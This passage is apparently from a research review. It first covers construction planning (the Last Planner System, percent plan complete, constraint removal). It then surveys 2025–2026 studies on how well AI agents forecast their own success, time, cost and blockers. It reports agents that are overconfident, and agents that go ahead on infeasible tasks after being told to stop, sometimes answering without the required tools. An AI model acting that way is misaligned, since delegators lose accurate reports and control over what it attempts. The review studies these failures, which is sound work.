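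The 42% is a rough guide to what screening could have caught. It includes two Stanford tasks held up by a backhoe, which Ballard counts as failures of execution. It leaves out much of Pacific Contracting's "plan" category, which the firm's operations manager, Bret Zabelle, says includes scheduling work when engineering or materials were missing. He argues that "engineering" should never appear as a reason, because a task without finished engineering should not have been in the plan. Ballard says the vast majority of the firm's failures were within its control. That share is 44% if it counts only "plan" and the firm's own crew, and 85% if it also counts every task promised without its inputs.

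At Stanford, Ballard attributed 28 of 57 failures to planning and 29 to execution, including all 18 caused by rain. Without the rain failures, planning accounts for 28 of the remaining 39, or 72%, though Ballard prints 28 of 38. Crews missed 80 promised tasks, but the record has reasons for only 58. In the week of 24 February, they missed 24 tasks and the team recorded six reasons.

Even a complete record can mislead, because people write down the last obstacle they met. Work on the small interior walls at Stanford, apparently the same walls as in the constraint form described earlier, appears in the record four weeks in a row. The reasons given for not finishing it were elevator drilling and rain, then a design change, then a change and a permit, and finally a shortage of workers. Removing any one week's obstacle would not have got the walls built.

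The civil engineering team on the theatre looked for the root causes of five failures by asking "why?" up to five times about each. One engineer had failed to send a site plan because of "conflicting demands" and reported being overwhelmed. The team found that it had underestimated the work because the city's rules on traffic analysis were stricter than it had assumed. Two of the five failures had this root cause, although the team had filed one under conflicting demands and the other under missing earlier work. People who delegate to AI agents face a similar problem, because an agent that reports being short of time may have misunderstood the task, in which case more time wouldn't help.

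Larger samples exist, but they don't settle the proportions. *A Quantitative Analysis of Data Collected From the Last Planner System* (Bortolazza and Formoso, 2006) covers 133 Brazilian projects and reports a regression on 96 of them. Problems with the workforce and with planning explained much of the variation in weekly PPC. This is partly automatic, because each cause is recorded for a missed task, and missed tasks lower PPC. The regression can show which causes vary most from week to week, but not what would happen if a planner removed one of them.

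### Does a higher PPC go with better results?

Ballard reports that crews whose PPC rose from about 50% to between 65% and 70% became about 30% more productive, with gains ranging from 10% to more than 40%. To explain the gains, he hypothesizes that crews at 50% PPC may spend only half their time on useful work and the rest waiting or looking for materials. If raising PPC to 70% lifts the useful share to 65%, output per hour rises by a factor of 65/50, or 30%. He did not measure these shares.

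If most projects run at about 50% PPC, their budgets should already allow for that many missed promises. Ballard and Tommelein find some support for this in a 2010 study, where the trend line puts productivity at 98% of budget when PPC is 50%. They conclude that the industry unknowingly plans for half its promises to fail. A contractor can therefore meet its budget while wasting a great deal of labour, and a crew that keeps more promises should beat the budget.

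At the refinery, one subcontractor was using 1.5 hours of labour for each budgeted hour when it began to promise only work that should and could be done. The ratio, which had been rising, then fell to 1.32 by the end of the job. The firm guessed that it would otherwise have reached about 2.5. Across the whole project, labour ran 28% over the estimate in each of two earlier periods and 1% over in the last, and all but two systems finished on time.

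Those project-wide figures can't isolate the effect of keeping promises. The consultants also taught foremen to redesign their work methods, and one crew cut the time to install a large pipe from more than four hours to 32 minutes. Total planned labour hours had also grown, from 28.9 million in March 1994 to 40.1 million in February 1995, which may have made the last estimate easier to meet.

Ballard also reviews two design projects that used parts of the system. One reached a PPC of about 70% and took 30% less time than standard for that type of building. The other averaged around 75%, finished about 10% early and cut design costs by 7%. Both results are encouraging, but a capable team with a cooperative client might keep its promises and finish early under any planning method.

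Moura notes that few studies across many projects have measured the impact of the Last Planner System, although it has spread to many countries. Formoso and Moura (2009), in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Last Planner System*, found some evidence that planning influences project performance, but some of the correlations were fairly low, which they attributed to limited data. They also found that good site management makes planning more effective, so the correlations are harder to interpret, because a well-run site is likely to have both a high percent plan complete (PPC) and a good result.

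Research in Chile often uses the schedule performance index, which compares a project's actual progress with its original plan. A value below 1 means the project is behind. Lagos, Herrera and colleagues (2023) report in *Methodology to Quantitatively Assess Collaboration in the Make-Ready Process* that earlier studies across projects found statistically significant positive correlations between this index and PPC. Such correlations are unlikely to be pure chance, but they may be weak, and they don't show that raising PPC would speed up a late project.

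The link may also depend on the type of project. *Key Last Planner System Metrics to Assess Project Performance* divided projects into high and low performers according to their schedules. Six planning metrics differed significantly between the two groups in high-rise building, but only one did in industrial construction. In *Last Planner System, Social Networks*, Castillo, Alarcón and Salvatierra (2016) followed nine projects from two Chilean firms for three months. They found that fuller use of the system was associated with closer contact among staff but not always with better performance, though nine projects are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

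### How a late project can score 100%

Ballard and Tommelein acknowledge that a project can fall behind schedule even when PPC is 100% and productivity is excellent, because PPC covers only promised tasks. Suppose a schedule requires twelve tasks a week, but only nine are ready each week. The crew promises and finishes those nine. Its PPC is 100% every week, yet after eight weeks it is 24 tasks behind, or two weeks of scheduled work. This can happen even if the crew isn't deliberately under-promising, because it may have no other work ready.

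Lookahead planning is meant to prevent such shortages. Lagos and colleagues describe two similar Chilean projects whose teams had comparable experience with the system. One was managed from the top down, and its groups prepared their work separately. It achieved high PPC but fell behind its long-term schedule because it had too little flexibility in its stock of ready tasks. The other, whose planners worked together more across groups, kept to its schedule significantly better. A comparison of two projects can't establish the cause, but it shows that the problem occurs in practice.

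Low PPC can mislead as well. From week 17 to week 23, Pacific Contracting never had more than four tasks to promise in a week, so each failure lowered its PPC by at least 25 percentage points. In its worst week, the firm completed one task out of four, for a PPC of 25%. Ballard suspects that the shortage arose because none of the general contractors the firm worked for had adopted the system, and few tasks were ready in time. At Rice, a high PPC may have hidden trouble. The architect had refused to take part, and design problems affected the job, but they would have shown up in schedule changes rather than in PPC.

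Muñoz and Cleary (2026), in *The pulse of production*, compared PPC with survey results on team health at one hospital project in Southern California. PPC correlated with trust at 0.75, and moderately with participation and commitment. People may keep more promises when they trust one another, or they may come to trust colleagues who keep their promises. Either would fit the theory behind the system. PPC also had moderate negative correlations with time management, visual management and quality. Muñoz and Cleary suggest that pressure to produce might explain this and call for further study. Because the study compared many indicators on a single project, some of these correlations could also be due to chance.

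Forecasts of the final schedule therefore need more than PPC. *Prediction of the project schedule performance outcome with last planner system* (Lagos, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) combines planning data with measures of collaboration and of progress against cost and schedule.

### Does removing constraints earlier raise PPC?

The evidence is promising but indirect. Chilean researchers measure percent constraints removed, the number of constraints a team removed in a period divided by the number it had planned to remove. In the research that Lagos and colleagues (2023) review, projects with higher scores also tended to have higher PPC and better schedule performance. But the measure tracks whether teams removed the constraints they had promised to remove, not how early they did so. A disciplined team would also probably do well on both constraint removal and project performance without one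 causing the other.

Two further measures deal more directly with timing. Constraint identation time records how far ahead a team finds its constraints, relative to the length of the lookahead plan. Constraint removal efficiency compares the time a team took to remove a constraint with the time it had planned. Lagos and colleagues take both from earlier work, including *Assessing the relationship between constraint management and schedule performance* (Lagos and Alarcón, 2021), which covers projects in Chile and Colombia. They report that both measures correlate with PPC. They also say that a full understanding would require linking PPC to the two lookahead measures described earlier, tasks anticipated and tasks made ready, and that the constraint measures only partly fill this gap.

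Ballard's cases show in more detail what teams did. At Stanford, the first project to use the constraint form, subcontractors rarely sent in their information beforehand, so the team spent most of the weekly meeting collecting it. At Zeneca, staff sent each subcontractor the form every week, checked all tasks due in the following five or six weeks, and assigned people to remove the constraints. Under their rule of "guilty until proven innocent", planners could mark a task as free of a constraint only if they knew that the constraint did not exist or was gone.

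Zeneca had the most rigorous screening and the highest PPC, but it was also easy to coordinate. It rarely had more than five subcontractors at work in a week, while another project at the time averaged ten. Rice sustained 85% without a fully developed lookahead process, so removing constraints early was evidently not necessary to reach that level, though it may have made the difference between 85% and nearly 100%.

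Many adopters of the Last Planner System never properly try lookahead planning. Bortolazza, Costa and Formoso (2005), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Implementation of the Last Planner System*, studied the causes of missed tasks in 51 Brazilian projects and concluded that most had limited success with lookahead planning. The larger Brazilian sample a year later pointed to the same weakness. Power and colleagues scored twelve projects at their consultancy from 0 to 5 on each part of the system. Weekly commitment planning averaged 73% of the maximum score, lookahead planning 55%, and learning from failures 43%. Weak results from such projects are poor evidence against removing constraints early, because many of the projects hardly did it.

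The consultancy then tried a weekly checklist of 38 yes-or-no questions on two projects for twelve weeks. The first project had a single contractor, who saw the system as the owner's demand, found little value in looking for constraints and did not act on the results. The second was a warehouse with eight trades and a more complex design, where one of the researchers worked on site with authority to correct the planning. Although the warehouse looked like the harder job, it kept its PPC above 80% when all parts of the system were in use. It also had a senior director's support and a facilitator who stepped in whenever the checklist showed a gap, so the checklist alone may not have been enough.

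## How accurately do AI agents predict their own success before starting?

AI agents usually predict that they will complete more tasks than they do. Four studies published between December 2025 and November 2026 compared forecasts with results, and every model tested was overconfident on average. Most models gave somewhat higher chances of success to the tasks they went on to complete than to the ones they failed. How well their forecasts separated the two groups depended heavily on the tasks, and on difficult software work they did only slightly better than guessing.

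### Forecasts on software tasks

Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) began with a simple case, giving models one attempt at writing each short Python program. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. They told the model not to solve the problem yet, and warned that failing a task it had said it could solve would have very serious consequences. The model replied only with its chance of success as a percentage, and attempted the task in a separate session.

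Reasoning models write out hidden intermediate steps before they answer, so they could have solved the whole problem before forecasting whether they would succeed. The researchers prevented this by switching reasoning off, but the models might have forecast better with it on.

All the models overestimated how many programs they would get right. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the programs they would get right from those they would get wrong.

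Changing a large existing program is harder, and so is forecasting the result. Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where each task is a change to a real software project, averaging 107 lines across about four files. One copy of each model did the work, and another forecast whether the first would succeed. The forecasting copy could search the code and read files and the project's history, but it couldn't run or change anything. If it had been able to start the work, it might have judged its own half-finished solution instead of the task.

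| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the baseline score from forecasting the model's overall success rate for every task. All three models score worse than that, and worse than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were nearly all close to 100%, so they could differ very little between the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed.

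The overconfidence is well established, since the smallest gap between predicted and actual success is 35 percentage points and the sampling error with 100 tasks is about 10 points either way. The AUROC figures are much less certain because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. The 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2 Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so these two models may be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good at telling which tasks they will complete.

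### Forecasts from the task description alone

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave the models less information, showing them only the instructions for each task. The tasks, published in October, involve typing commands into a terminal, for example to configure a server or process data. Each model gave five forecasts per task, which the researchers averaged, and then made up to 32 attempts, so the researchers could compare the forecast with a measured success rate instead of a single lucky or unlucky run.

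The study compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, with two nine-billion-parameter models that can run on a consumer device. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal work. Each mean forecast below is the sum of the success rate and the reported overconfidence.

| Task set | Model | Success rate | Mean forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
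| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

All three models forecast lower success on the second, harder set, and their forecasts fell by nearly as much as their success rates. The forecasts therefore reflect general task difficulty to some extent, but they reflect each model's own limits much less. On the easier set, the three mean forecasts lie within 9 points of each other, while the success rates span 31 points.

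On a task involving authentication over a network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, was more accurate on another task, where it forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 forecast 96% on that task and succeeded 29 times.

On the easier set, GLM-5.2 made the most accurate forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), against about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. But GLM-5.2 would have scored 0.20 by always stating 73%, its average success rate, so a delegator who already knew that rate would have gained nothing by using the forecasts without adjustment.

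### Household tasks in simulation

The newest models with published forecasts of their own success worked in simulated homes. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in November on 100 tasks, ranging from waving a hand to chores such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down. The agent received a camera image and a text list of the objects in view. Before acting, it predicted which requirements it would meet within a fixed number of rounds and gave its confidence that this list would be exactly right.

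Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would meet nearly all the requirements. Calibration error ranged from 0.14 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The predictions separated successes from failures much better than on the software tasks, with AUROC between 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna.

The mix of tasks probably explains a good part of that. Fifteen of the 100 needed only a bodily action, while 35 combined several goals. An agent can get a high AUROC on such a mixture by being more confident about the easy kinds. The software tasks were all substantial changes to large programs, so agents had fewer obvious differences to use.

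The simulation also interfered with about half the runs, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding. An agent cannot predict which object it will drop, so some of the failures are weak evidence of how well it knows its own abilities. It could still have allowed for accidents in general, and the models' high confidence suggests they allowed for too few.

### Are judgments better before or after the work?

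Kaddour and colleagues found signs that models predict success less accurately after the work is done than before it starts, though one would expect the reverse. They showed another copy of each model the finished change and asked for the probability that it was correct. AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, each lower than before the work. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The fact that all three are declines is only weak evidence, since chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

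Yang and colleagues found that all eight models judged their own success more accurately after doing the work than before starting it. Calibration error also fell, for example from 0.34 to 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its probability of eventually succeeding after every call and again after submitting. The first estimate came after one tool call, so it is almost a pre-execution forecast. The last estimate distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first for four of the models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

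| Tasks and models | Early forecast | Later judgment | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 software tasks, three models | Before the work, after reading the code | Another copy reads the finished change but cannot run it | Lower for all three, none significantly |
| 499 software tasks, ten models | After the first tool call | The same agent, after submitting | Significantly higher for four |
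| 100 household tasks, eight models | Before the first action | The same agent, with a view of the final state | Higher for five, lower for three |

Part of the disagreement arises because studies measure the agent's judgment at different times. Suppose an agent expects to complete ten tasks and completes five, so half its forecasts are right. If it then looks around the room and recognizes all five successes and four of the five failures, nine of its ten judgments are right. Accuracy rises because the agent can now see what happened.

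The AUROC figures also measure different things. Kaddour's team measured whether successful tasks received higher probabilities than failed ones. Yang's team measured whether the agent was more confident when its judgment was right, including when it correctly judged that it had failed. The difference matters little before the work, because the agents nearly always expected success, but it matters afterwards, when some of them correctly report failure. Even by the measure Yang's team used, later judgments showed no clear advantage in discrimination.

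What the agent can see afterwards probably matters more. Someone who has put a key on a table can check by looking at the table. A change to a program can look reasonable and still fail a test, and the reviewing agents could not run tests. One task in the Kaddour experiment was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was finding the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading the finished change, the reviewer found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed.

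Kaddour's team suggest that a plausible solution anchors the reviewer, who stops thinking about what makes the task difficult. Asking reviewers to look for bugs raised AUROC again for two of the three models. This fits their explanation, but these differences were not significant either. A useful test would be to let half the reviewers run the program and see whether the disadvantage disappears.

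Estimates made during the work are no easier to interpret. In the Barkan experiment, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Their confidence rose first on tasks they would complete, which improved their AUROC, and then slowly on tasks they would fail, which lowered AUROC below its starting value. For these models, a delegator might do best to ask for an estimate after the model has briefly explored the task.

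In the Kaddour experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, on successful and failed tasks alike. But these estimates came from a separate copy of the model, which was prompted to look for signs of confusion in an attempt it hadn't made, and an unfinished repair can easily look like a failing one.

In *Last Step Matters* (2026), whose tests included Qwen3.5-122B, agents doing long web searches became less overconfident as they worked but were still far too confident at the end. Their mean confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, while their success rate was 31%.

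### Do stronger models forecast better?

Stronger models succeed more often, which reduces their overconfidence even if they are no better at telling which tasks they will complete. Much of GLM-5.2's advantage seems to come from its higher success rate. On the easier terminal tasks, its mean forecast was only 6 points above Qwen3.5-9B's, but its success rate was 31 points higher.

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by general ability. On the short Python programs, stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. However, the Claude family had more room to improve, and most of its models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

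On the longer software tasks, where the researchers could leave reasoning switched on, the reasoning models forecast their success about as well as the other models or worse, though the researchers had expected reasoning to help. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks themselves, became much less overconfident as it worked.

Other evidence also suggests that model family matters. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. Larger and more recent models were generally better at passing on the questions they would have got wrong. Claude models did particularly well and Gemini models poorly. The test used questions rather than long tasks, but it measured self-knowledge through the models' choices, so the difference between families can't be just a habit of quoting high percentages.

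Results for newer models don't show a simple improvement. In the household tests, GPT-6.1 Terra beat GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at the tasks and at judging them, although Sol and Sonnet are nominally the stronger models. Terra also had the lowest calibration error before the work but the second-lowest AUROC. GPT-6 Luna had the highest AUROC and a calibration error of 0.35. With 100 tasks per model, differences of a few points may be chance, but a delegator could reasonably prefer Luna if there is a record of past tasks to correct its predictions, and Terra otherwise.

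*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time on questions that require searching through documents. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more and was closer to its actual accuracy. The models stated their confidence with their answers, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that at least one leading model still stated very high confidence in September 2026.

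### Forecasts of time and cost

A delegator also wants to know how long a subtask will take and what it will cost. In the most recent test of time forecasts, *AgentTime* from October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, and then timed them in separate runs without a deadline.

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
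|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

With a typical error of 2.6 times, a task forecast to take 15 minutes might well take 6 or 39. But forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual time. Much of Sol's error was a consistent threefold overestimate, which a delegator could correct by dividing its forecasts by three.

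As with the household tasks, the agents could sort these tasks more easily because they were varied. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs without seeing the original code, and both forecast around an hour and a half for most of them. Claude's runs averaged 85 minutes, close to its forecast, but GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecast was four times too high. Neither could tell which programs would be quick to rebuild and which would be slow. Giving Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the documentation, and then a place to experiment, did not consistently improve their forecasts on the same kind of task.

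*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested whether models could pick the slower of two tasks when the one that looked more complicated did not necessarily take longer. The models did no better than chance. Their time estimates were also four to seven times too high, often minutes for work that took seconds. A likely reason is that their training text describes how long people take.

Agents underestimate how much a task will cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimate how many tokens, the pieces of text that providers bill for, they would use. Every model's estimates were too low, especially for input tokens, perhaps because an agent rereads its growing history at each step, so the total rises much faster than the amount of new work.

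The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its forecasts explained about 15% of the variation. Correlations improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet. Forecasting cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2, which still forecast moderately well.

Better forecasting methods may not help much before a run starts. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of earlier runs to forecast token use. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, its forecasts before the run were off by 144,000 tokens on average, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own estimates after inspecting the task. The trained model had a large advantage only once the run had started. The agents were particularly bad at stating their uncertainty. Their ranges were meant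 to contain the actual token use 90% of the time but did so only 53% of the time.

Some of the error is unavoidable because an agent may approach the same problem differently each time. In the Bai study, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Before an agent starts, a good forecast can give its success rate on a task but cannot identify which attempts will succeed, because nothing has yet happened to set them apart. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, on a text-based household game before training it to forecast better. In the first few steps, the model's confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. At the very start, it could not tell which attempts at the same task would succeed (AUROC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance).

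### Choosing which subtasks to hand over

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using an agent's success estimates to rank tasks, and correcting them before treating them as probabilities. A delegator should therefore not read an agent's "90%" as a 90% chance. If the delegator has no record of past tasks to base a correction on, the agent's overall success rate on comparable work is a better guide than the forecasts were in the Kaddour experiment.

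Ranking tasks by forecast helps only modestly when the forecasts are weak at separating successes from failures. Suppose GPT-5.2 Codex completes 35 of 100 tasks like those in that experiment, and its forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the observed AUROC of 0.62. If the delegator hands over the 50 tasks with the highest forecasts, about 43% will succeed, compared with 35% of a random 50. An AUROC of 0.80 would raise this to 55%, and perfect sorting to 70%.

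How useful the forecasts are also depends on the stakes. Suppose the delegator requires a 75% chance of success, as for the payment switch in the billing example. After correction for overconfidence, practically none of the 100 tasks would reach 75%, so the delegator should keep them all. If a 20% chance were enough, as for comparing row counts, about 95 would qualify. In both cases the delegator could have made nearly the same decision from the overall success rate. Weak forecasts are most useful when the required chance is close to that rate. If the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.80, about eight of the 100 tasks would reach 75%, and the delegator could hand those over with some confidence.

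Forecasts are even less reliable for choosing between agents. On the easier terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-9B was slightly more confident on average than Tmax-9B but completed fewer tasks. Someone who gave work to the more confident agent would tend to pick the wrong one. Each agent's forecasts need their own correction before they can be compared.

Asking several agents about the same task is not much of a safeguard either. Counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, the three models in the Kaddour experiment made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Mostly, the models agreed that hard tasks would succeed.

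## Can agents find what blocks a task before they begin?

Agents can find some blockers before they begin, but how many they find depends on what they can look at first. In *HiL-Bench*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The model found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

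Blockers in the billing migration could become visible at different points:

| Where the blocker shows | Example | How the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|
| In the request or the list of tools | The agent has no tool for reading the old database | Read the request and the tool list |
| In the files, database or application | The customer table has two "balance" columns, and no document explains which to export | Inspect them without changing anything |
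| Only during the work | The new database rejects some of the old records | Do part of the task |

Reading and inspection won't reveal the rejected records, though loading a small sample might.

### Missing tools

A missing tool should be one of the easiest blockers to spot, because the agent can see its full list of tools before it starts. Cheng, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (May 2026) with FeasiGen, a method for turning solvable tasks into infeasible ones. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four public collections, each task with a fixed set of tools. They then removed from each task the tools that every successful run had used. For example, if one agent paid a bill using the account, payment and email tools, and another used the account, payment and calendar tools, FeasiGen would remove the account and payment tools.

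This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (95%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

Cheng and colleagues told the agents to judge, before starting, whether the available tools were enough for the task. If they were not enough, the agents had to reply with the word STOP and name what was missing. They were not allowed to fill the gap from their own knowledge or improvise with unrelated tools. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agents went ahead anyway. The table shows six of the nine models.

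| Model | False continue rate, average of four collections | False continue rate on tau-bench | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
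| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Even the best model missed nearly a quarter of the blockers, although it had explicit instructions to look for them. Most models did worst on tau-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its longer chains of tool calls make a gap harder to notice. For example, an agent may see that it can look up the customer and the order but fail to check whether it can issue the refund.

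Larger models were not reliably better. In the older Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model went ahead more often than the 70-billion-parameter one because it tended to offer partial answers or alternatives instead of stopping. Written reasoning before the answer lowered the false continue rate by about 15 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it by about 5 for the largest.

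On average, agents used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens when they went ahead as when they stopped. Better detection could save less than this, because the two averages cover different tasks. The tasks on which an agent overlooked the missing tool may have been longer and would have used more tokens in any case.

Some of the false continuations may also have been harmless. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand, and in 91 the agent answered without calling any of the required tools. They regard these answers as correct and suspect that the models had memorized them from the public collections. However, for every model and collection, they report exactly as many infeasible tasks "correctly completed" as false continuations, so the tasks counted as correct probably include some with wrong answers. Someone delegating a task might welcome a correct definition from an agent without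 its dictionary tool, but not confirmation of a payment that the agent had no way to make.

### Does a separate planner catch more?

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models. A planner judged whether the task was feasible and listed the capabilities it required, and an executor used the tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went ahead on 54.6% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but on 17.5% when GPT-5.5 planned for it.

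Most of this improvement could come from using a better model to judge feasibility. GPT-5.5's rate was 23.5% on its own, which already accounts for 31 of the 37 percentage points. Other pairs are better evidence that the planning role itself matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 7.3% as the planner for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose rate was 57.8% alone, reached 2.6% as the planner for GPT-OSS-120B.

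But a planner that always replied STOP would have a false continue rate of zero. Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so they did not measure how often the planners would have stopped feasible ones. For their combined score on both kinds of task, they used the success rate of the executor working alone on feasible tasks, which in effect assumes that the planner never stops a feasible task by mistake.

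False stops matter because most tasks that a delegator hands out are probably feasible. Suppose 10 subtasks out of 100 are infeasible. Cutting the false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5% would prevent about four pointless runs. If the planner also stops five of the 90 feasible subtasks by mistake, it prevents more useful runs than pointless ones, though a wrongly stopped subtask may need only a second look.

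Cheng and colleagues ran the single agents on feasible tasks but did not count false stops separately from other failures. Their success rates therefore give only an upper limit on how often the agents wrongly stopped. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the feasible tasks in the largest collection, so it wrongly stopped on at most 16.7% of them. On tau-bench it completed 19.4%, so the limit is 80.6%, which is too high to be informative.

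### Contradictory requests

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the drawbacks of checking, because it tests the same prompt on feasible and infeasible requests. In each test, an agent receives a screen and a request and must give the next action. It should stop if the request contradicts itself, such as one to save a file by clicking the delete button, or if the request contradicts the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue.

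The researchers ran each model with and without a prompt telling it to check the logic of the request and the evidence on the screen before acting.

| Model | Prompt to check feasibility | Stopped when the request contradicted itself | Stopped when the request contradicted the screen | Correct action on feasible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 4% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 51% | 48% | 76% |
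| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 31% | 12% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 59% | 42% | 67% |

Adding one instruction made a large difference and did little or no harm to performance on feasible requests. This is good evidence that agents often overlook contradictions because nobody has told them to check. Even with the instruction, both models missed at least four in ten contradictions. These tests, published in September, cover single actions by models that were no longer the newest, so they don't show how well a current agent would check a long task.

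### Blockers that the description does not reveal

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues published in April, focuses on blockers that an agent discovers as it explores. It has 300 tasks with 1,131 blockers. Half the tasks require changing a real software project, and the other half require writing a database query to answer a question. The researchers started with tasks that leading models could usually solve, and specialists then removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each.

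| Type of blocker | Share | Example from the database tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database that has no definition of "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Select "countries in the Middle East", a region with more than one accepted definition |
| Contradictory information | 22% | Report on schools in northern California, but for a list of schools in the south |

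The agent can ask about these gaps through a tool called `ask_human`. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers in place of a person by comparing the question with a hidden list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise it receives the reply "irrelevant question". A single question can resolve only one blocker, so a general request for more details doesn't help.

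Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different one. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is

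2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 0.145

An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 0.80.

The next table compares the agent's pass rates when it has all the information and when it has to ask for it. The agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

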